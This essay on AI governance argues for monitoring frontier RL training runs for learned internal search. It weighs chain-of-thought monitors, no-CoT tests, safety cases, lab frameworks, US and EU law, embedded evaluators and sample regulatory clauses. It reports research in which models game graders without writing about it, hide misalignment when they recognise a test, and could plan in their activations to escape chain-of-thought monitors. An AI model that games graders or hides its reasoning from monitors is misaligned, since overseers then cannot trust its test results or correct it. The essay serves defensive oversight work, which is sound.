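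The researchers checked that the method responds to a model with a known tendency by applying it to versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in a version trained to exploit the grader's scoring rules.

The study also shows why labs can't rely on written reasoning to detect this tendency. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to suit it in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, they acted to suit the grader without writing about it.

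None of this shows that o3 was searching. It could have learned a simple rule such as "do what the grader checks for", or it could have predicted the reward for each option and chosen the one with the highest. Højmark and colleagues measure how much the model's beliefs about the grader affect its behaviour, and either mechanism would produce that effect.

### The case against searching for search

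Internal search is a capability that can serve good or bad aims. Customers want a coding model to compare several repairs before it changes their program, and developers expect useful models to plan. If nearly every frontier run produces some internal search, an alarm will only confirm what the lab already assumed. By contrast, a test for reward-seeking shows whose preferences the model follows.

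However, labs do impose restrictions for capability alone. OpenAI extended its monitoring of Astra because of what the model might be able to do in a cyberattack, whatever its aims. Search is a weaker reason for restrictions, because hacking ability has an obvious route to harm and search does not. Search matters if it lets a model do enough planning in its activations to avoid writing down something a monitor would need to see. The lab should therefore measure how many steps and alternatives the model can handle, as well as whether it searches. A model that can compare sixteen four-step routes internally probably still has to write out a forty-step plan.

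A second objection is that resources are scarce, but compute is the less serious concern. Suppose an RL run produces a trillion tokens. Misconduct monitoring with a 20% overhead would use as much compute as processing another 200 billion tokens. Testing fifty checkpoints with a total of 100,000 short answers, at about 1,000 tokens each including the prompt, would take 100 million tokens, or 0.05% of the overhead for misconduct monitoring.

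Skilled staff are harder to find. The people who could design edits to a model's activations also investigate real incidents, and Lindsey describes a growing need for those investigations. A search monitor that delayed the investigations would probably do more harm than good. The lab can limit the demand on their time by running only automated tests with short answers until a score rises, but someone must still prepare the edits in advance if the lab wants to check an alarm quickly.

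Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind have stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now recommend that interpretability researchers choose a problem that matters for making advanced AI go well, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first.

The main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests because it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted an activation pattern linked to this recognition, the rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. They had found the pattern using a single pair of contrasting prompts, and this method worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders, a far more elaborate way to separate activations into interpretable features.

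The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It judged them partly by how accurately they reconstructed activations, and later concluded that it couldn't tell what a given level of accuracy was useful for. A lab building a search monitor could easily make the same mistake. If a probe's score rose from 0.60 to 0.70, the lab would know that the probe had improved but not whether the model could now hide anything important. The team also warns that networks compensate for edits, which makes the results hard to interpret. This is a serious problem for a search monitor because its best evidence comes from edits.

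These criticisms apply to any measurement with no practical test of its value, so they don't rule out a search monitor. Nanda and colleagues themselves count the discovery of implicit planning among the field's successes. But their advice suggests that labs should start by examining the answers a model gives without written reasoning, and use probes and edits only when those results leave a question open.

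### The case for it

The main reason to monitor search is that labs still depend on written reasoning, while models are becoming able to do more without it. In August, OpenAI said its monitors evaluate Astra's chain of thought across all its work as an agent, including during training. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) repeats the institute's earlier warning that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

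A monitor that reads the chain of thought can fail without any visible sign. Suppose it flags 50 attempts to cheat per million tasks early in a run and 10 later on. The model may be cheating less, or it may have stopped writing down its plans, and the monitor can't easily distinguish the two cases. If the model has also become much better at comparing plans in its activations, the lab should be slower to treat the drop as good news. The lab could then rely less on written reasoning and more on tool actions and activation probes.

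For routine measurement, testing no-CoT ability probably provides this warning with less effort, and without any need to prove that the model searches. But no-CoT ability also rises when recall improves, and better recall does little to help a model conceal a plan. A lab would therefore still need the route puzzles to find out whether the model has become better at planning.

The other argument is that intermediate checkpoints reveal changes that tests of the finished model miss. A single test at the end could not have shown the growth in o3's reward-seeking, for example. Safety training might also teach a model to behave well on the final tests without removing its tendency to seek reward. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes failures that appeared when OpenAI staff began to use a long-running model and that the company's pre-deployment evaluations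 had missed.

These cases support testing more often and under more realistic conditions, but researchers found all of them without testing for search. A lab could reasonably use its next hour of staff time for another reward-seeking test instead. The best reason to test for search is that it affects how far the lab can trust its other tests. A model that predicts how a grader would react to each possible answer can choose the one that makes it look aligned. Højmark and colleagues caught models doing this because the models wrote about it. If a model did this in its activations instead, a good test result would be much harder to interpret. Another reason, from the mesa-optimization argument, is that search would make a model better at pursuing a wrong objective, but this depends on more speculative assumptions.

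### Comparing the targets

The four possible targets differ in what they measure, what they cost and what a lab could do about a bad result:

| Target | Validity | Cost | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct | Direct evidence of harmful acts, but misses acts that look harmless or that nobody anticipated | About 20% of the inference compute monitored | Stop the activity and fix the weakness |
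| Reward-seeking | Causal evidence about whose preferences the model follows, but results vary between tasks | Six fine-tuned copies per checkpoint for each pair of parties in the coding tests | Change the graders or training tasks, and distrust good scores on alignment tests |
| No-CoT ability | Direct measure of unwritten problem-solving, but includes recall | Short answers, with little staff time | Rely less on written reasoning |
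| Internal search | Closest to hidden planning, but needs successful edits to confirm it | Short answers, plus skilled staff to design the edits | Find the tasks that produced it and test how the model uses it |

Misconduct monitoring should come first because it is the only one of these checks that can stop harm in progress. No-CoT tests take so little compute that a lab could run them on every checkpoint. Testing fifty checkpoints for reward-seeking with one pair of parties would require 300 fine-tuned copies, so a lab would probably test only five or six checkpoints. Full tests for search make the most sense when no-CoT ability rises on puzzles that require comparing alternatives.

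An experiment could settle whether search belongs on this list. A lab would train copies of a small model to differ in how well they plan without writing out their reasoning, then give each copy tasks with a flaw in the scoring rule. It would measure how often a chain-of-thought monitor misses the copies' attempts to exploit the flaw. Search scores would be worth the extra staff time if they predicted the missed attempts better than no-CoT ability did. Otherwise, the lab could keep only the no-CoT test.

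## Writing the monitoring into safety frameworks and reporting rules

If testing for search is optional, a lab can drop it whenever a run falls behind schedule. A written rule would make that harder. Companies have already published safety policies, and California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of them into law. These policies and laws mostly address other dangers, but some of their rules would still cover a discovery that a model had learned to search.

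### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September 2026, shortly before it resumed RL training, OpenAI published guidelines on what developers should document. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies safety cases to decisions about both development, including training and fine-tuning, and release.

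A safety case starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For an RL run, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe to continue to the next checkpoint. Three smaller claims could support it:

1. The model can't reach the internet from its training environment.
2. If it tried to, the lab's monitors would notice in time to stop it.
3. It can't plan a complicated attempt without writing down something that a monitor would recognise.

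Tests for internal search would provide evidence about the third claim. If at the last checkpoint the model could compare only two routes without writing, and it can now compare sixteen, the third claim would be weaker. The lab would then have to find new evidence for it or show that the first two claims are enough without it. An imperfect test is suitable here because its result can change how much the lab relies on written reasoning without deciding by itself whether the run continues.

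The third claim matters a great deal to OpenAI. In its November study, OpenAI calls monitorability "a core pillar" of its safety cases and acknowledges that it has relied on chain-of-thought monitoring to achieve it.

The guidelines also cover operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI is working on a framework to codify them, but for now it treats full safety cases as an aspiration. It doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The company writing the argument also usually wants to continue the run, so it could leave out the third claim. Someone outside the training team should therefore check whether any claims are missing and whether the evidence supports those included.

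### What the companies' own frameworks cover

Early frameworks tied testing to how much computation training used. In 2023, OpenAI planned to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. (Effective compute usually counts better algorithms as extra computation.) This rule would suit RL badly because an entire run could pass without a test. If pretraining took 100 units of effective compute and the lab last tested the model when pretraining ended, the next test would be due at 200 units, so an RL run that used 80 units would not require one.

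OpenAI took a different approach in 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a growing set of automated tests, backed by detailed expert studies. It explains that advances in reasoning let OpenAI improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. Automated tests are much better suited to frequent checkpoints, but developers still need a schedule for running them.

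Current frameworks differ in how far they apply during training. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, risk assessment "may" take place during development, but the main evaluations come before deployment. The framework applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models used inside the company that might circumvent oversight, so it may not cover a checkpoint halfway through a run. OpenAI's practice has since gone further. In August, it said that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and that it will revise its Preparedness Framework to cover training and deployment together.

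Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, is organised around a safety roadmap and a series of Risk Reports, and provides for external review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on monitoring during training and evaluations. In its original *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), Google DeepMind aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The three-month interval would at least produce some tests during a long RL run.

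Google DeepMind came closest to naming hidden reasoning as a danger in itself. Its February 2025 framework sets out two levels of "instrumental reasoning", which is reasoning about how to get into a position to achieve a goal. At the first level, the model is stealthy and understands its situation well enough that it might undermine human control unless the developer adds safeguards. At the second, the developer couldn't rule this out even by monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning. Internal search could help a model reach the second level, but a model that only compares routes on a map would reach neither.

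OpenAI has similar categories. In the second of its three tiers for loss of control, a model can reliably avoid detection, including by chain-of-thought monitors. In the third, monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that the model is evading human control. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself. In its August report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but it lists two limitations: these capabilities might be stronger than it believes, and relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Testing successive checkpoints could help with both.

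The consequences of crossing a threshold also vary. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI won't deploy the model without further safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it. OpenAI applied this approach to Astra before it was sure that the model had critical hacking abilities. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold because they did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

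According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of the companies' 2025 policies, reaching an alert threshold at Google DeepMind leads to a response plan, which bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required particular safeguards at particular levels of capability. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI examines how the company later changed its commitments and concludes that it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it wouldn't follow in practice. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary.

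Under these frameworks, a lab could treat internal search as evidence about a model's ability to avoid monitoring, without setting a threshold for search itself. OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out, which is sensible for a danger that tests can usually exclude. A lab would need to be careful about applying this practice to internal search, because no current test can exclude it and every capable model would count as having crossed the threshold.

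### What the law would require

A lab might confirm, halfway through an RL run, that its model has learned to compare routes in its activations. If the model has caused no harm and evaded no controls, the laws adopted so far would probably not require the lab to report this promptly to anyone.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Under section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code, the framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

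The lab would have to assess the finding if its own framework treated hidden planning as part of a catastrophic risk. It would then send a summary of the assessment to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within three months. When it released the model, it would also have to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. It could redact trade secrets but would have to keep the unredacted version for five years. The law does not separately require the lab to record every test result.

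Section 22757.13 sets a shorter deadline of 15 days for reporting critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Solving a route puzzle doesn't meet this definition. If the model had instead planned in its activations during ordinary training how to get a forbidden command past a monitor, the lab would have to decide whether that met the definition.

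Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027 and adds article 44-B to the state's General Business Law. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. This deadline is tighter than California's, but it would make little difference here because a finding of learned search without harm or subversion would probably not count as an incident. As in California, any duty to assess such a finding would depend mainly on what the developer had put in its framework.

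**The European Union.** Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. Their developers must evaluate them, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including risks that arise from development. Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code's safety and security chapter comes closer to the proposed monitoring than either state law:

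- Appendix 1 lists long-horizon planning among the capabilities that can be sources of systemic risk, so a developer following the Code would have good reason to assess the finding.
- Measure 1.2 calls for lighter tests at chosen points during the model's life, which the developer can define by training compute or stage of development.
- Commitment 7 requires a report on the model's risks, normally by the time the developer puts the model on the market.
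- Measure 10.1 requires the developer to keep its safety documentation for at least ten years.

The Code also sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, for first reports of serious incidents, but the route puzzle would not count as one. Even if the finding was important enough to include in the model report, the EU's AI Office might not learn of it until months after the developer could have changed the run. California could learn of it sooner, but only if the developer had included hidden planning in its risk assessment. These rules can change, so a lab would need to check the version in force when an alarm occurred.

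**Proposals in the US Congress.** Three major proposals were before Congress in early December 2026. According to *Transformer*'s *The strongest AI bills yet*, all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so a finding of learned search could affect that decision, but only after the training run had ended. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is more relevant because it would put government evaluators inside companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

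### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model shortly before its release, when it is too late to compare the early stages of a run. In Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the AI safety organisation argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It gives three general reasons why such tests are insufficient:

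- A model may do serious harm while only the developer is using it.
- Safety depends on the developer's procedures and monitors as well as on the model.
- A model may recognise a test and behave better than usual.

Apollo Research (2026) proposes embedding evaluators in the company with the same access as employees. To monitor for learned search, they would need the base model, the checkpoint from just before RL and a series of later checkpoints. Apollo also argues that evaluators need access to a model's internals because models can recognise tests. Without that access, evaluators could measure no-CoT ability but could not check an alarm by editing activations.

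In September 2026, leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that this may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions. Apollo proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four that developers should be able to make with confidence:

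1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. It never attempted to do so while in use inside the company.
4. The developer would detect reasoning about such subversion.

Evidence of learned internal search bears mostly on the fourth claim. It could show that the developer had less chance of noticing the model's reasoning, though it would not show that the model wants to subvert anyone.

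Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a trial, now under way, in which six Apollo staff work inside OpenAI for four months. They examine models during training, evaluation and internal use, and one question is whether OpenAI could detect reasoning relevant to subversion. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to tell whether a reassuring result came from a thorough investigation or a restricted one.

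Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and three other assessors. He argues, however, that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, promised in September. The pilot's "scoped" access supports that criticism. Such access might still be enough for a search monitor if the evaluators can choose which checkpoints to test. If OpenAI chooses them, it could unintentionally leave out the part of training when search appeared.

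The British government's approach is less demanding. In its December primer, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. This definition is broad enough to include activations, so a developer could improve monitorability even if written reasoning became less informative. AISI cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers have a poor understanding of how well they work and what their limits are.

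UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The institute says it wants to work with industry on practices that could later inform formal standards, and it isn't trying to impose requirements on developers. Developing practices first makes sense for search monitoring, since a standard needs a test that several labs have tried. *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy paper from the AI policy institute IAPS, goes further and recommends minimum standards for monitorability, with a way to verify that companies meet them.

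### Objections to a formal rule

Developers could object that test results would reveal trade secrets. Competitors might infer from a sudden rise in no-CoT ability that the company had changed its architecture, and results broken down by task might reveal what it trains on. An outside reviewer can partly solve this problem by examining the sensitive material and publishing only a conclusion, as Apollo Research suggests. But a bare conclusion such as "no sign of search" would hide how thorough the tests were, so the reviewer should also publish the types of test, the number of checkpoints tested and the estimated detection rate. None of these need reveal the training tasks.

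Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators may also need to keep their test sets from developers. This applies strongly to the route puzzles, because a lab that trained on them would make the results meaningless.

Another concern is the **security of model weights**. A thief could steal any of fifty saved checkpoints, and outside access creates further risks. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine the threats that arise when remote evaluators get access to more than a model's inputs and outputs, along with technical safeguards. For search tests, the access evaluators get can depend on the stage of the investigation. To measure no-CoT ability, they only need to send questions to a checkpoint. If an alarm requires edits, they can make them on the developer's computers without receiving the weights. The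 lab can also delete most checkpoints after testing them, as long as it keeps the pre-RL checkpoint and those on either side of any alarm.

The most serious objection is that a rule could lock developers into an immature test. If legislators had required filler-token tests in 2024, labs could have complied for years with a test that misses the large gains some models make when a problem is repeated. OpenAI's old doubling rule, for example, became less suitable as RL grew more important. A law can reduce this risk by requiring developers to choose, justify and report their tests, while leaving the technical details to guidance that experts can revise quickly.

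### Two specimen clauses

A rule could require a developer to disclose its results or to pause at a threshold. A disclosure clause might read:

> Before an RL run above the compute threshold, the developer shall record which tests for internal search it will use, which checkpoints it will test and what result it will treat as an alarm. It shall test the last checkpoint before any RL as the baseline. Within 15 days of confirming an alarm, and within 30 days of the end of every run, it shall give the regulator all results, including those from abandoned tests and repeated stretches of training. If it omits a planned test, it shall explain why.

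A pause clause might read:

> If a test score exceeds the score of the last checkpoint before any RL by more than the regulator's threshold, the developer shall stop updating the model's weights within 24 hours. It may resume when an independent evaluator confirms that the score was an error, or that the developer can still monitor the model effectively.

A false alarm is much more disruptive under the pause clause than under the disclosure clause. If onset is rare, about half of all alarms could be false even after correction for repeated testing, and each alarm would stop the run while an evaluator investigated. The regulator could require a pause only after edits had confirmed the alarm, but a developer could then avoid pausing by never finishing the edits. Under the disclosure clause, a false alarm takes some staff time and appears in the final report with an explanation. The developer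 has the same incentive to delay confirmation, but it must still hand over the results when the run ends.

With **a gradual onset**, the gain from extra computation might rise by 0.2 points per checkpoint, as in the earlier example. A pause clause with a 6-point threshold would then stop the run at around the thirtieth checkpoint, even though the model would have hardly changed since the twenty-ninth. After the run resumed, almost every later checkpoint would also be over the threshold. The regulator could raise the baseline to avoid repeated pauses, but the model could then gain another 6 points before the next pause. Under the disclosure clause, the regulator would receive the whole curve and could see the steady rise.

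Both clauses use the last checkpoint before any RL as the baseline because a developer could otherwise reset the comparison by starting a new run. If it divided the same training into five runs of ten checkpoints, each run would show a rise of only 2 points.

**A lab that runs no tests** would never cross the threshold, so it could easily avoid the pause clause. Requiring it to run some test would not be enough. For example, a test might detect a certain improvement 80% of the time, with a 0.02% chance of a false alarm at each use. If the lab used a quarter as many problems, the standard error would double, and the test would detect the same improvement only about 9% of the time. The false alarm rate would stay the same, so the weaker test could look equally rigorous.

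The disclosure clause makes such a choice visible, because the regulator receives the results and could ask how many problems they were based on. It also gives the developer less reason to weaken the test, since a positive result doesn't automatically stop the run. The developer still has some reason to do so, because a positive result could attract scrutiny, so the regulator could require developers to try their tests on small models deliberately trained to search and report how many the tests detect. An embedded evaluator could also check whether the developer ran other tests without reporting them.

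Present evidence supports the disclosure clause, preferably as confidential reporting to a regulator with a fixed review date. The required tests should measure ability without chain of thought and performance on puzzles that involve comparing alternatives, because both need only short answers. Activation edits should be reserved for investigations after an alarm until researchers have shown that such edits can confirm search in a language model.

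A mandatory pause would need a justified threshold, and nobody has established how much internal search makes a model dangerous. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes OpenAI's proposal for a broader pause, in which developers would have to prove their safeguards adequate before passing agreed levels of capability. The first check would concern monitorability, and perplexity would help show when a model had reached a level, but OpenAI has not specified the level or how to pass the check. The proposal does address the competitive disadvantage of pausing, because several labs would follow the same rule.

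Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that advances in capability must not come at the expense of the ability to scrutinise AI. A pause rule based on measured failures of oversight could serve that aim more directly. For example, a lab could plant flaws in its training tasks, measure the share of the model's attempts to exploit them that its monitors miss, and pause if that share exceeds a limit set before the run. The rule would apply whether the model had hidden its plan in its activations or the monitors had overlooked it.
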